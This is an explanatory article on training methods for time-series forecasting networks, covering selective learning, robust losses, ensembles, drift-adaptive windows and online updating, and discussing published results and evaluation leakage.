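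Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, compared published predictors with ones that a computer picked without any theory. They generated 29,000 accounting ratios and selected those with a t-statistic above 2 over the same years as a published study. After those years, the published predictors kept 53% of their original return and the data-mined ones 51%. So a predictor can lose about half its return without being published. But the data-mined ratios often captured the same ideas as published ones, such as how fast a company invests, so traders who acted on published research may have weakened both.

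Chen and colleagues also used data from 1963 to 1980 to pick the 20 strongest types of ratio. Returns from these ratios didn't fall on average from 1981 to 2004, although they would have if the selection had fitted noise. After 2004, returns were only 40% of their original size, so these patterns were probably real and later weakened. Chen and colleagues note that other researchers attribute this decline to the internet and to traders learning from academic papers.

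## Which training methods try to separate signal from noise?

Training methods that try to separate signal from noise either give suspicious values less influence on the network or limit how closely the network can fit any value. Nobody can observe the noise directly, so each method relies on an assumption about it, for example that it is hard to predict or that a network learns it late in training, and throws away signal where that assumption is wrong.

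### Selective learning

Ordinary training gives every timestep in the horizon equal weight in the mean squared error. *Selective Learning for Deep Time Series Forecasting* proposes leaving some of them out:

1. Train a small reference model, usually DLinear, on the training data until its error stops falling.
2. Train the main network for one pass and store its residuals, which are the actual values minus the forecasts.
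3. After each pass, flag the timesteps whose stored residuals are the most spread out (the "uncertainty mask").
4. In every training window, flag the timesteps where the network's error is smallest compared with the reference model's (the "anomaly mask").
5. Calculate the mean squared error on the remaining timesteps only, and update the weights.

Step 3 is possible because the training windows overlap. With a horizon of 96, the network forecasts most timesteps 96 times in each pass, once from every distance between 1 and 96 steps. The method measures the spread of those residuals by their entropy. If they follow a normal distribution with variance σ², the entropy is

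½ × ln(2πeσ²)

Entropy rises with the variance σ², so ranking timesteps by either gives the same order. The weights change during a pass, so the residuals come from slightly different versions of the network. The resulting error has a proven upper bound, which shrinks with a lower learning rate or fewer updates per pass.

The score in step 4 is

S = |actual − network's forecast| − |actual − reference's forecast|

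The reference model's error estimates the lowest error any model could reach at that timestep. A large S means the network still has something to learn there. The method drops the timesteps with the smallest S and recalculates the score at every update, so a dropped timestep can return later.

The paper's formula and its written description combine the two masks differently. Each mask marks a timestep with 1 to keep it and 0 to drop it. The formula joins the masks with "or", so it drops a timestep only if both masks flag it. According to the description, the method drops timesteps that are uncertain or anomalous, so one flag would be enough. On ETTh1, each mask flags 30% of timesteps. If the flags were independent, the method would drop 9% of timesteps under the formula and 51% under the description.

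The experiments match the paper's prose better than its printed formula. On exchange rates, the researchers used only the anomaly mask, at 90%. Under the printed formula, an unused uncertainty mask would keep every timestep, so the anomaly mask would have no effect. Yet the error changed when they varied one mask with the other at zero. The code therefore probably drops a timestep when either mask flags it, unless it handles a single mask as a special case.

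### How much it helps

The researchers trained six networks with and without the masks on eight datasets. The percentages in their summary average only the six datasets in their main results table, so the last column below averages all eight:

| Network | Fall in error, as reported | Fall in error, all eight datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Informer | 37.4% | 39.6% |
| Crossformer | 15.6% | 15.3% |
| TimesNet | 8.4% | 9.3% |
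| iTransformer | 6.5% | 5.9% |
| TimeMixer | 4.3% | 4.2% |
| PatchTST | 3.8% | 3.5% |

They say the method helps in all 192 combinations of network, dataset and horizon, although a few squared errors are the same to three decimal places with and without it. The gains are largest for the older networks, which overfit most. On exchange rates, the masks cut Informer's error at a horizon of 96 days from 0.906 to 0.408, but that is still five times the 0.081 from repeating the last value. TimeMixer with the masks had errors of 0.078 at 96 days and 0.808 at 720, almost the same as the 0.081 and 0.810 from repeating the last value.

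Randomly chosen masks of the same size barely changed iTransformer's error on ETTh1 (0.457, against 0.458 without masks). The uncertainty mask alone lowered it to 0.431, the anomaly mask alone to 0.436, and both together to 0.415, so the gain depends on which timesteps the method drops. When iTransformer was trained on readings from one electrical transformer (ETTh2) and tested on another (ETTh1), the masks cut its error from 0.622 to 0.501. Fitting one machine's noise shouldn't help on another, so this is some evidence that the network had fitted less noise.

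The researchers kept each network's other settings and tuned only the two masking ratios. Their default ratios vary widely, from 10% for both masks on electricity use to 10% and 60% on ETTh2. They recommend tuning the uncertainty ratio first, then the anomaly ratio, then searching nearby values, but they don't state which data they used for their own search. If they used the test period, the gains include some luck. For example, if 20 pairs of ratios were equally good and their results differed by about 1% by chance, luck could account for about half of PatchTST's gain but very little of Informer's.

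### What the masks detect

The uncertainty mask flags timesteps for which the network changes its forecast as newer data arrive. It doesn't measure noise in the actual values. All the residuals for one timestep share the same actual value, so their variance is the variance of the forecasts.

Suppose the coffee shop's training data include the festival month of 160 and the month of 50 that followed, and the network has learned the true rule. The forecasts from one, two and three months ahead are:

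| Month | Forecasts | Standard deviation | Actual sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Festival | 84, 90, 92 | 3.6 | 160 |
| Month after | 52, 113, 108 | 27.5 | 50 |

Past sales contained no sign of the festival jump, but the mask keeps that month because the forecasts for it barely differ. The mask flags the following month, even though the rule forecasts it almost perfectly once the festival sales are known.

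A test on artificial series supports this concern. The researchers built noise-free series from a straight line and daily, weekly and yearly waves. Without masks, iTransformer's mean squared error was 0.0295. Flagging 5%, 10% and 20% of timesteps as uncertain raised it to 0.0475, 0.1569 and 0.1640. The mean absolute error hardly changed when 10% were flagged, so most of the increase in squared error came from a few large misses. The researchers advise caution when using this mask on clean data.

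The anomaly mask has a different weakness. These invented cases show how the score behaves:

| Timestep | Network's error | Reference's error | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern that only the reference has learned so far | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| Festival jump that both miss | 76 | 76 | 0 |
| Noise that the network has memorised | 1 | 8 | −7 |
| Nonlinear pattern that the network has learned and a linear reference can't | 1 | 8 | −7 |

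The score is the same for memorised noise and for a learned nonlinear pattern, so the mask drops both. The mask also does not reliably catch anomalies, because S can never be larger in size than the gap between the two forecasts, however extreme the actual value is. If the network forecasts 84 for the festival month and the reference forecasts 90, S is 6 and the month may stay in training. If the forecasts are swapped, S is −6 and the method probably drops the month. In practice, once the network fits a value more closely than the reference does, the mask stops that value from affecting the network's weights.

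The mask limits memorisation, but it also discourages the network from learning anything that the reference model can't. This drawback is smaller than it seems, because if the network starts to forget a pattern, its errors grow and the pattern returns to training. On exchange rates, a 90% mask keeps only the 10% of timesteps where the network does worst relative to the linear model, so training mostly teaches it to catch up with that model.

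Flagging up to 20% of timesteps as anomalies barely changed the error on the noise-free series. But a linear model can in principle continue a straight line plus waves exactly, so this result can't show how much nonlinear signal the mask removes. Comparing reference models is more informative. Simple ones worked better on ETTh1 and exchange rates, while more complex ones worked better on weather data, which have regular cycles, but the choice made little difference overall.

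Rare but real events, such as storms, can also look like anomalies. Because the mask changes during training, the network can return to these events after learning more common patterns. Fixing the mask in advance raised iTransformer's error on ETTh1 from 0.415 to 0.426. The researchers acknowledge that forecasts of extreme events may still suffer and recommend fine-tuning the network after deployment if such events matter. Their results average over whole test periods, so they don't show how well the networks forecast rare events.

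### Reducible loss and related methods

The anomaly score comes from other areas of machine learning. The selective learning researchers cite a 2022 paper by Mindermann and colleagues, which proposed training on points that are "learnable, worth learning, and not yet learnt". For each example, the method subtracts a reference model's error from the error of the model being trained. Training then concentrates on examples where this difference, called the reducible loss, is large. Later work applied the idea to reinforcement learning and to choosing which words a language model learns from.

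Mindermann and colleagues trained the reference model on held-out data. Selective learning trains it on the same data as the main network, because patterns in a time series change and a reference trained on a separate period might miss some of them. The reference can then memorise noise. If the noise at one timestep is 8 and the reference memorises half of it, its error is 4, and a network with an error of 8 appears to have 4 left to learn, all of which is noise. Selective learning relies on the reference being too simple to memorise much, but DLinear still has about 226,000 weights when the lookback window and horizon are 336 steps each.

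*WaveBound* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2022) estimates a lower limit on the training error for each timestep and each series. When the network's error falls below that limit, the method adjusts the update so that the network doesn't keep fitting unpredictable values. WaveBound came before selective learning, although the researchers describe selective learning as the first attempt to address overfitting at the level of single timesteps.

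Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Amortized Predictability-aware Training Framework for Time Series Forecasting and Classification*, keep difficult training windows but reduce their weight. At each update, they sort the windows by error, divide them into equal-sized groups, and give less weight to groups with larger errors. They adapted the idea from Co-teaching, a method for images that discards examples with large errors because their labels are probably wrong. Applying Co-teaching directly to time series could make forecasts worse, because a window that is hard to predict may still contain useful information.

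Error is a good guide to noise only early in training, because a network that has memorised a noisy window has a small error on it. Zhang and colleagues therefore add coarser groupings as training continues, which brings more windows into the low-weight groups. They also train a second network, and each network uses the other's ranking of the windows. Across eleven forecasting networks, the average fall in error ranged from 2% to 10% on long-range forecasts and 3% to 15% on short-range ones. In forecasting, however, every outcome contains noise, so networks may not learn clean examples first.

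Yang et al. (2025), in *Not All Data Are Good Labels*, change the target values that a forecasting network is trained to predict. They train a simple network to reconstruct the series and use its output to replace targets that the forecasting network would overfit. They report better forecasts from several networks on eleven datasets. However, if the reconstruction smooths away a real spike, the forecasting network won't be trained to predict it.

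### Early stopping and weight penalties

Early stopping ends training when the network's error on a validation period hasn't improved for a set number of passes through the training data. The forecaster then keeps the weights from the pass with the lowest validation error. This helps if the network learns the signal faster than the noise.

A weight penalty, such as the one in ridge regression, has a similar effect. In the earlier regression with ten correlated inputs and 600 months, five training steps learned 97% of the common movement and 25% of each other combination. A ridge penalty of 1.67 learns 75% and 25%. The errors beyond the noise are almost the same:

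| Where the signal lies | Fully trained | After 5 steps | Ridge penalty of 1.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the common movement | 0.0165 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| In one other combination | 0.0165 | 0.0081 | 0.0075 |

Both methods mainly suppress combinations of inputs that vary little, whether those combinations contain signal or noise. Both also need validation data to choose when to stop or how strong to make the penalty, and time series provide few independent examples. At a horizon of 336 hours, the four validation months of ETTh1 contain only about eight non-overlapping periods of that length, so the stopping point that scores best on them depends partly on chance.

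Neural networks usually apply the penalty as weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update. *Moirai 2.0* (2025), a later version of Salesforce's pretrained forecasting network, uses a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.1, so each update at the full learning rate shrinks the weights by 0.01%. The right strength can be hard to find. *SAMformer* (Ilbert, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) found that an optimiser with weight decay could match their usual one, but the results were very sensitive to the strength of the decay.

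### Sharpness-aware training

Sharpness-aware training looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low error. Instead of minimising the training error L(w) at the weights w, it minimises

the largest L(w + e) for any small change e with a size below ρ

In each update, sharpness-aware training first moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the error fastest, then calculates the correction there and applies it to the original weights. Suppose one solution has a training error of 0.10 that jumps to 0.50 after a small change in the weights, and another has an error of 0.15 that rises only to 0.18. Ordinary training favors the first, and sharpness-aware training favors the second. The hope is that fitting noise exactly requires precise weights, while fitting a broad pattern doesn't.

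Ilbert and colleagues trained a small transformer on 10,000 artificial examples in which the target was a linear function of the input plus noise. The transformer could represent this function but failed to learn it. Its attention weights became stuck after the first pass through the data, so each series attended almost only to itself. Fixing those weights at random values helped, and sharpness-aware training brought the network close to the best possible solution.

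Fitted noise may not be the main reason for the failure. Ilbert and colleagues mention severe overfitting in one place, but elsewhere they rule it out because the attention layers add only 2% more parameters, and they blame difficulties in training attention instead. As with ridge regression, the number of parameters is weak evidence of whether a model overfits. Sharpness-aware training may therefore help by finding a better solution, not only by fitting less noise.

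SAMformer, a network for real data, combines sharpness-aware training with RevIN and a single attention layer. Its average error on eight datasets was 17% lower than the same kind of transformer had without sharpness-aware training. On ETTh1 at a horizon of 96, the error fell from 0.509 to 0.381. Sharpness-aware training also improved TSMixer, a network without attention, by about 10% and made its results more consistent. On road traffic at a horizon of 192, it lowered TSMixer's average error over five runs from 0.637 to 0.433 and the standard deviation from 0.444 to 0.009.

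Exchange rates were again the exception. Sharpness-aware training cut the transformer's 96-day error from 0.292 to 0.161, but that is still twice the error of repeating the last value. The method also adds a setting, ρ, that the forecaster has to choose, and SAMformer generally needed a value above 0.7 to beat TSMixer.

### Robust losses

Under squared error, a miss of 76 affects the network's weights 19 times as strongly as a miss of 4, while under absolute error both have the same effect. Suppose the coffee shop sells 120 a month for five months, then 80, 84, 85, 88 and, because of a festival, 160. The best single forecast for those last five months is their mean, 99.4, under squared error and their median, 85, under absolute error.

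Recent networks often use the pinball loss, which extends absolute error from the median to other quantiles. For a quantile q, the loss is q times the error when the forecast is too low and 1 − q times the error when it is too high. At q = 0.9, a forecast that is too low is penalized nine times as much as one that is too high by the same amount, so the network learns to forecast a value that the actual outcome should exceed only 10% of the time.

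*FlexCast* (2026) computes this loss after applying the inverse hyperbolic sine to the rescaled values. This function leaves small numbers almost unchanged and compresses large ones, so 0.1 stays at about 0.1, 10 becomes 3.0 and 100 becomes 5.3. Because the function always increases, the ideal quantile forecast is the same after converting back. *TS-ICL* (2026) applies the same function to its inputs to limit the effect of outliers.

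A robust loss gives less weight to rare large values, which is right when they come from a faulty sensor but wrong when they are real sales, as for a shop that must stock enough coffee for festivals. If sales reach 160 bags in one month out of five, a shop that orders 85 every month will run out. Even without a robust loss, a network may fail to predict spikes. *Baguan-TS* (2026) reports that, early in training, forecasting networks predicted smooth trends and suppressed regular spikes, even when identical spikes were in the lookback window. It found that training the network to fit the patterns in that window closely restored the spikes without making the trend forecasts worse.

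### Ensembles and residual boosting

Averaging several networks reduces the part of the error that varies between them. For squared error this follows from an exact identity, which Liang and colleagues use to motivate DeepBooTS:

error of the average forecast = average error of the members − average squared distance of the members from the average forecast

If two networks forecast 90 and 110 and the actual value is 104, their squared errors are 196 and 36, which average 116. The average forecast is 100, and its squared error is 16. The reduction of 100 is the square of each network's distance from the average forecast, 10. Averaging therefore helps only when the networks' forecasts differ, and it can't remove noise that both have memorised. The average forecast can be worse than the best single network's, but its squared error is never larger than the average of the networks' squared errors.

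DeepBooTS builds this idea into one network. Each block estimates part of its input and passes on only the remainder. A separate branch turns the estimate into a partial forecast, and the network corrects each partial forecast by subtracting the previous corrected one. If three blocks produce partial forecasts of 20, 50 and 134, the final forecast is 134 − (50 − 20) = 104, ignoring the learned weights.

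Liang and colleagues prove that the upper limit on the forecast's variance is smaller with subtraction than with addition, because errors that the blocks share partly cancel. But subtraction also cancels any signal the blocks share, so lower variance doesn't guarantee lower error. They also say that each block focuses more on examples that earlier blocks got wrong. Selective learning does nearly the opposite by dropping values that seem impossible to learn. Focusing on the errors should work better if the remaining error is signal, and selective learning should work better if it is noise.

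Liang and colleagues report an average improvement of 15.8% over the strongest recent networks. The longer lookback window explains part of this. Their best results use 336 past steps, and when other researchers gave rival networks longer windows, the gap shrank. The table shows errors averaged over four horizons:

| Dataset | DeepBooTS, 336 steps | PatchTST in the DeepBooTS comparison | PatchTST with a longer or tuned window |
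|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | 0.158 | 0.205 | 0.167 |
| Weather | 0.227 | 0.259 | 0.228 |
| Road traffic | 0.373 | 0.481 | 0.394 |

In the last column, the electricity and weather results come from the selective learning experiments, and the traffic results come from those of Ait Yahia and colleagues. DeepBooTS still leads, but by 0.4% to 5%. In tests that forecast a single series from its own past, it lost to an earlier transformer, Periodformer, on three of eight datasets. The gap was largest on exchange rates, where DeepBooTS had an error of 0.429 against Periodformer's 0.353. In that dataset, most of what a first block leaves unexplained is probably noise.

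### Smoothing before training

Forecasters sometimes try to remove noise before training by smoothing the series. If they smooth the whole series before splitting it, both the training and test inputs contain future values. A centred three-month average of the coffee shop's sales replaces month 8 with the average of months 7, 8 and 9, which is (115 + 85 + 120) ÷ 3 ≈ 106.7. A model meant to forecast month 9 from data up to month 8 can then recover month 9's sales by multiplying the unrounded average by 3 and subtracting the sales for months 7 and 8, which gives 320 − 115 − 85 = 120.

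Even the latest smoothed value on its own leaks a lot of information about the future. In a series of pure noise, it explains a third of the variance of the next raw value, when it should explain none. If the forecaster also scores the model against the smoothed series, the figure rises to 44%, because neighbouring averages share two of their three months. Methods that fit waves to the whole series and discard the fast ones have the same problem, since every smoothed value depends on all later values in the series.

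To avoid leaking future values into the inputs, the forecaster can smooth each lookback window separately, using only values inside it, and score the forecasts against the raw series. DLinear computes its moving average within the window. However, an average of only past values lags behind the series, and a three-month average lags by one month.

Smoothing can also remove the signal even when it causes no leak, because it assumes that the signal changes slowly. The coffee shop's signal alternates from month to month, so smoothing would remove most of what a model could have learned. Its monthly sales range from 80 to 120, but their three-month averages range only from 95 to 107.

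### Methods that assume a fixed signal

All these methods assume that the signal in the training data will stay the same. RevIN can adjust for a new level or scale, but not for a new relation between past and future. Suppose the coffee shop's training data end with the first three months of the subscription scheme, when sales were 115, 110 and 105 bags. The old rule misses these by 31, 22 and 13 bags, and these errors look like noise under the assumption that the old rule still holds.

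Selective learning would stop the network from learning from these months once it fitted them better than a reference model that had mostly learned the old rule. The weighting scheme of Zhang and colleagues would give them less influence because of their large errors, and a robust loss would give them less influence than squared error does. *Moirai 2.0* sets the scale of each training sample from its first 30% and discards samples whose remaining 70% deviates strongly from that part. This keeps training stable but also removes some examples of real jumps in level.

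Ensembles and sharpness-aware training treat the new months the same as the old ones. Boosting would concentrate on the new months, but with only three to learn from, it would fit their noise along with the new rule. Early stopping and weight penalties can respond to a change only if the validation period comes after it. They then weaken the old pattern, as in the earlier example of a coefficient that halved, but they can't make the network learn the new rule.

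## What can be done when the pattern itself changes?

To learn a new pattern, a model needs data from after the change, and at first there is little of it. Most remedies give recent data more weight, so the noise averages out over fewer observations.

### Rolling windows and exponential weights

A rolling window trains the model on only the last n observations and drops the oldest each time a new one arrives. Exponential weighting keeps every observation but shrinks its weight by a fixed factor with each step into the past. For a simple average, the update is

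new average = α × latest value + (1 − α) × old average

With α = 0.1, the latest value has a weight of 0.1, and the two before it have weights of 0.09 and 0.081. The result is as noisy as a plain average of (2 − α) ÷ α values, which is 19 for α = 0.1 and 3 for α = 0.5. In the earlier example of a mean that rises by 0.02 a step, the best α is about 0.11, and its extra error of 0.091 equals that of the best plain window. How quickly the forecaster discounts old values therefore matters more than which of the two methods they use.

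After a sudden break, the best window of data for forecasting can include some values from before it. According to Capponi and colleagues, Pesaran and Timmermann showed in 2007 that this window balances the bias from older data against the variance from using only newer data. Suppose the noise has a variance of 1 and the mean jumps by 0.5. Two steps later, averaging the two new values adds 0.5 to the expected squared forecast error, while averaging a very long record adds only about 0.25, even though nearly all of that record is out of date. Ten steps after the jump, the best average covers 12 or 13 values, including two or three from before it.

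A forecaster who doesn't know how fast the series is changing can average the forecasts from several windows, an approach that Capponi and colleagues trace to Pesaran and Pick (2011). The table gives the extra error for a mean that rises steadily:

| Values averaged | No drift | Rise of 0.02 a step | Rise of 0.04 a step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.204 | 0.214 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.112 | 0.148 |
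| 20 | 0.050 | 0.094 | 0.226 |
| 40 | 0.025 | 0.193 | 0.697 |
| Average of the four forecasts | 0.058 | 0.097 | 0.214 |

The combined forecast is never the best, but it avoids the large errors that a badly chosen single window can make.

### Choosing the model together with the window

The best training window also depends on the model. Capponi and colleagues prove an upper limit on forecast error with three parts: the error from patterns the model can't represent, the error from estimating it on limited data, and the difference between conditions in the training window and today's. In their example, the true relation is a drifting straight line plus a small fixed wave. If the slope changes by η at each step, the best window scales as η^(−1/2) for a linear model and η^(−3/5) for a flexible one. Ignoring constants, a drift of 0.0001 gives about 100 observations for the linear model and 250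 for the flexible one. The flexible model forecasts better only if the wave is large enough to outweigh the error from using older data.

They also built a procedure that compares candidate models in pairs, each trained on a different window, and chooses a separate stretch of recent data for each comparison. For monthly returns of 17 US industries from 1990 to 2016, its R², measured against a forecast of zero rather than the historical average, was 0.049, 14% higher than that of the best fixed window. The gain varied between recessions. In 1990 the procedure's R² was 0.027, while the shortest fixed window's was 0.009 and the longer ones' were negative. In 2001 its R² was 0.125, but a long window reached 0.117, so old data did not always hurt forecasts, even in a recession.

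### A window that adjusts to unknown drift

Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, choose the window without knowing the rate of drift. In their setting, each time step supplies one independent observation, and the distribution behind it may change at every step. If a model trains on the last r observations, its error has an upper limit with two parts:

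statistical error + drift error

The statistical error comes from having only r observations and shrinks in proportion to 1/√r. The drift error is the difference between the current distribution and those in the window. Nobody can measure it directly, because the current distribution has supplied only one observation. But doubling the window can't raise the drift error by more than the difference between the last r observations' distribution and that of the last 2r, and the data do allow an estimate of this difference. The algorithm uses it as follows:

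1. Start with r = 1.
2. For each model in the chosen family, calculate the average loss on the last r observations and on the last 2r, and find the largest gap between these averages for any model.
3. If the gap is at most 4S(r), where S(r) is an upper limit on the statistical error, double r and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise, stop and train on the last r observations.

Their theorem guarantees that, with high probability, the error is within a constant factor of the bound for the best possible window, plus a very small term for having compared several windows. If the data never drift, the algorithm does almost as well as training on the whole record. They also prove that, for classification, no algorithm can improve on the theorem's guarantee by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

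That constant can be large, and the proof allows a factor of 21. Suppose the aim is only to estimate a mean that jumped from 0 to 1 a hundred steps ago, with a noise variance of 1. Take S(r) as 1/√r and ignore the noise in the averages themselves:

| r | Average of last r | Average of last 2r | Gap | 4S(r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.71 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
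| 128 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.35 |

The algorithm stops at 128 observations, 28 of which are out of date. Its extra error is 0.056, compared with 0.010 if it used only the hundred new values and 0.81 if it used the whole record of 1,000. But if the jump had happened only fifty steps ago, every gap would be below its threshold and the algorithm would use the whole record. The full version of S(r) has further terms that would make it even slower to detect a change. The algorithm therefore protects against large or long-standing changes better than against recent ones.

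Step 2 is practical for linear regression and some classifiers, but finding the largest gap over every possible setting of a deep network is much harder. The theory also assumes independent observations, which overlapping windows don't provide. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (Mazzetto, 2024) removes another limitation, the worst-case value for S(r), when the task is to estimate the shares of different categories. If 100 of a retailer's 10,000 products make up nearly all its sales, the statistical error is about a tenth of the worst-case value. The algorithm estimates a limit on this error from the data, so it can respond to smaller changes.

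### Updating a network while it is in use

Online updating keeps training a network after deployment, usually with one small step for each new example. FSNet, the method in *Learning Fast and Slow for Online Time Series Forecasting* (2022), also adjusts the network's filters according to recent errors and keeps a memory of earlier events. OneNet (2023) combines the forecasts of two networks and adjusts how much each contributes as their errors change.

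When the forecast horizon is long, the correct answers arrive late. A network that forecasts the next 96 hours can't learn from the complete result until those hours have passed, so its newest complete example is always at least 96 hours old.

The original tests of FSNet and OneNet ignored this delay. *Fast and Slow Streams for Online Time Series Forecasting Without Information Leakage* (Lau, Shao and Yeung, 2025) illustrates the error with a horizon of four steps. The network forecasts steps 8 to 11 and then trains on the true values for those steps. Its next forecast covers steps 9 to 12, and the test scores all four, although the network has just trained on three of them. With a horizon of 96, it has already trained on 95 of the 96 values it is scored on. *Act Now* (2024) describes the same leak.

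Zhao and Shen (2024), in *Proactive Model Adaptation Against Concept Drift for Online Time Series Forecasting*, measured how much difference it makes. These are the mean squared errors on ETTh2 at a horizon of 96 hours:

| Method | Updated with the leak | Updated without the leak | Never updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSNet | 1.087 | 6.213 | 6.019 |
| OneNet | 0.993 | 8.257 | 6.019 |
| PatchTST, simple updates | 4.367 | 5.770 | 6.178 |

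(For FSNet and OneNet, the last column gives the error of the plain convolutional network that FSNet extends.) OneNet had looked like the best method but turned out to be worse than not updating at all. Across all the tests, updating without the leak had 107% more error on average than updating with it. Zhao and Shen take this gap as evidence that the series drifts during the delay. But a network that trains on the values it will be tested on also learns their noise, so the gap would exist even if the series never changed.

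### Corrected methods and their results

Later methods try to make up for the delay in receiving actual values without using future data. Lau and colleagues train on complete recent examples and also make quick corrections from partial ones, using the network's own forecasts in place of the values that have not arrived yet. Zhao and Shen's PROCEED compares the current lookback window with the newest complete example and rescales the network's weights according to the difference. It learns to do this from pairs of past windows taken in random order. *Unmix Drift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) splits that comparison into components before combining them. Its error was lower than PROCEED's in 44 of 45 tests, but by only 2.7% on average.

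Simple updating can make forecasts worse. In tests by Lau and colleagues, it raised DLinear's error on ETTh2 at a horizon of 48 from 3.389 to 6.251, and in one-step-ahead forecasts of road traffic the weights diverged until the error reached about 10^15. Their own method avoided both failures, but it raised iTransformer's error on electricity use by 22% to 25%. They suggest this may be partly because they had not tuned the networks' settings for online updating.

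Results also vary between papers. For PatchTST on ETTh2 at a horizon of 96, Zhao and Shen report that PROCEED lowered the error from 6.178 to 5.555. When Li and colleagues ran PROCEED on the same task, the error rose to 6.828.

These researchers train on the first 20% of each series and test on the last 75%, which makes updating look more useful than it would be for a well-trained network. The training data cover only 120 days on ETTh2 and 73 days, starting in January, on the weather data, which span a single year. Most of the test period therefore falls in seasons missing from the training data, and updating partly makes up for the short training period. This helps explain why simple updates cut the convolutional network's error on weather at a horizon of 24 from 3.301 to 0.868. Simple updates improved PatchTST, a stronger network, by no more than about 4% on weather, electricity and traffic,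 although they improved it by 12% to 18% on ETTm1.

### Learning relations that last

A forecaster can also look for relations that held throughout the training period, so that the model relies less on temporary ones. *Tackling Time-Series Forecasting Generalization via Mitigating Concept Drift* proposes such a method, ShifTS, for forecasting one series with the help of outside variables:

1. Rescale each window with RevIN.
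2. Join each outside variable's lookback window and horizon, and cut the result into overlapping slices as long as the horizon.
3. Learn one weight per slice, shared by all training examples. Set weights below the average to zero and rescale the rest.
4. Add up the weighted slices to form a new variable, and train the network to forecast it along with the target.
5. Pass the forecast of this variable through a small network and add the result to the target's forecast.
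6. Reverse the rescaling.

Because each slice has the same weight at every date, a link that appears only occasionally should receive little weight. Training uses the true future values of the outside variables, but after training the network has to forecast the new variable itself.

ShifTS lowered iTransformer's average error by 14% on flu-like illness, 15% on exchange rates and about 5% on each of the four electricity transformer datasets. The reported gains for an older transformer, Crossformer, were much larger, between 54% and 82%, but nearly all of that came from RevIN:

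| Dataset | Crossformer | With RevIN only | With ShifTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flu-like illness | 3.705 | 0.815 | 0.668 |
| Exchange rates | 0.819 | 0.475 | 0.470 |
| ETTh1 | 0.254 | 0.085 | 0.076 |
| ETTh2 | 0.937 | 0.205 | 0.194 |

Most of the improvement came from correcting changes in level and scale. The steps aimed at concept drift cut the remaining error by 18% on flu-like illness but by only 1% on exchange rates, where another rescaling method, SAN, did better on its own (0.415). The main comparisons also lack a simple baseline, such as repeating the last observed value.

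ShifTS can discard a relation that was unstable in the training data, but it can't predict that a stable one will change later. If the coffee shop had recorded the weather, ShifTS might have learned which links between weather and sales were reliable. It would still have forecast a slump after every busy month once the subscription scheme began.

### The price of adapting quickly

The coffee shop also shows how little a model can learn from a few new observations. In the three months after the scheme began, sales fell from 120 to 115, 110 and 105. A straight line fitted to these months alone matches them exactly, but it forecasts that sales will keep falling by 5 a month, to 100 the next month and 45 after a year. Under the true new rule, sales would settle near 100, so the model has adapted immediately but learned mostly noise.

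A model with more inputs needs more new data. Take again the linear regression with 100 inputs, trained on 2,000 observations before the relation changed. The noise and both the old and new signals have a variance of 1, so always forecasting the average has an extra error of 1.00. In a mild change, the squared differences between old and new coefficients add up to 0.5, and in a severe one to 1.5. The forecaster can keep the old model, train a new one on new data only, or average the two models' forecasts:

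| Change | New observations | Old model | New model | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 150 | 0.55 | 2.00 | 0.64 |
| Mild | 250 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Mild | 500 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Severe | 150 | 1.55 | 2.00 | 0.89 |
| Severe | 250 | 1.55 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Severe | 500 | 1.55 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

After a mild change, the new model needs about 280 observations before it beats the old one. With 10 inputs instead of 100, it would need about 30. Averaging the two models works well in the middle of this range because their errors are unrelated and partly cancel. The old model's error comes from outdated coefficients, and the new model's comes from noise.

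### When to leave the model alone

Keeping the old model is the better choice when the change is small compared with the error of estimating a new one. Retail sales seem to be such a case. Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, tested ten models on daily sales of 28,298 Walmart product lines and weekly sales of 15,053 products from online sellers. Each model learned from all the series in a dataset at once. The schedules ranged from retraining at every new observation to never retraining, and retraining less often lowered computing costs while maintaining accuracy. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) reports possible savings in computing costs of up to 75%, along with more stable forecasts. Models trained on thousands of series gain less from a few more weeks of data than a model trained on one. These results come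 from ordinary trading, so they don't show that a retailer could skip retraining after a lasting change in how customers buy.

A simple baseline works better when the old relation has mostly disappeared and there are too few new data to fit a new one. After the severe change, 60 new observations are too few to fit 100 new coefficients reliably, and the historical average beats the old model. In the first three months of the coffee shop's scheme, always forecasting 100 would have beaten the old rule. On exchange rates, where repeating the last value is already hard to beat, updating gains little. At a horizon of 48 days, the method of Lau and colleagues reduced DLinear's error only from 0.194 to 0.192.

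## Does pretraining on many series remove these problems?

Pretraining on many series greatly reduces fitted noise and helps a network continue unfamiliar levels and shapes, because the model can learn things that one short series can't show. After a series changes, it has few useful observations of its own, but other series may have gone through something similar. Pretraining helps with a changed pattern only if the model's inputs show the change and its training data contained something like it.

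### One network per series

Forecasters used to train a separate model for each series, and on short records neural networks did badly. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2018), in *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods*, compared ten machine learning methods, including several kinds of neural network, with eight statistical ones. They used 1,045 monthly series, each 81 to 126 months long, and tested on the last 18 months. Their main error measure, sMAPE, is the average of

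2 × |actual − forecast| ÷ (|actual| + |forecast|)

so a forecast of 90 when the actual value is 110 counts as a 20% error. The table includes ARIMA, a family of linear models that use past values and past errors:

| Method | Error one month ahead | Training error |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing, chosen automatically | 7.12% | 2.30 |
| ARIMA | 7.19% | 2.59 |
| Last value, adjusted for the season | 8.58% | 3.66 |
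| Standard neural network | 8.39% | 2.11 |
| Regression tree | 10.28% | 1.74 |
| LSTM, a recurrent network | 11.67% | 1.84 |

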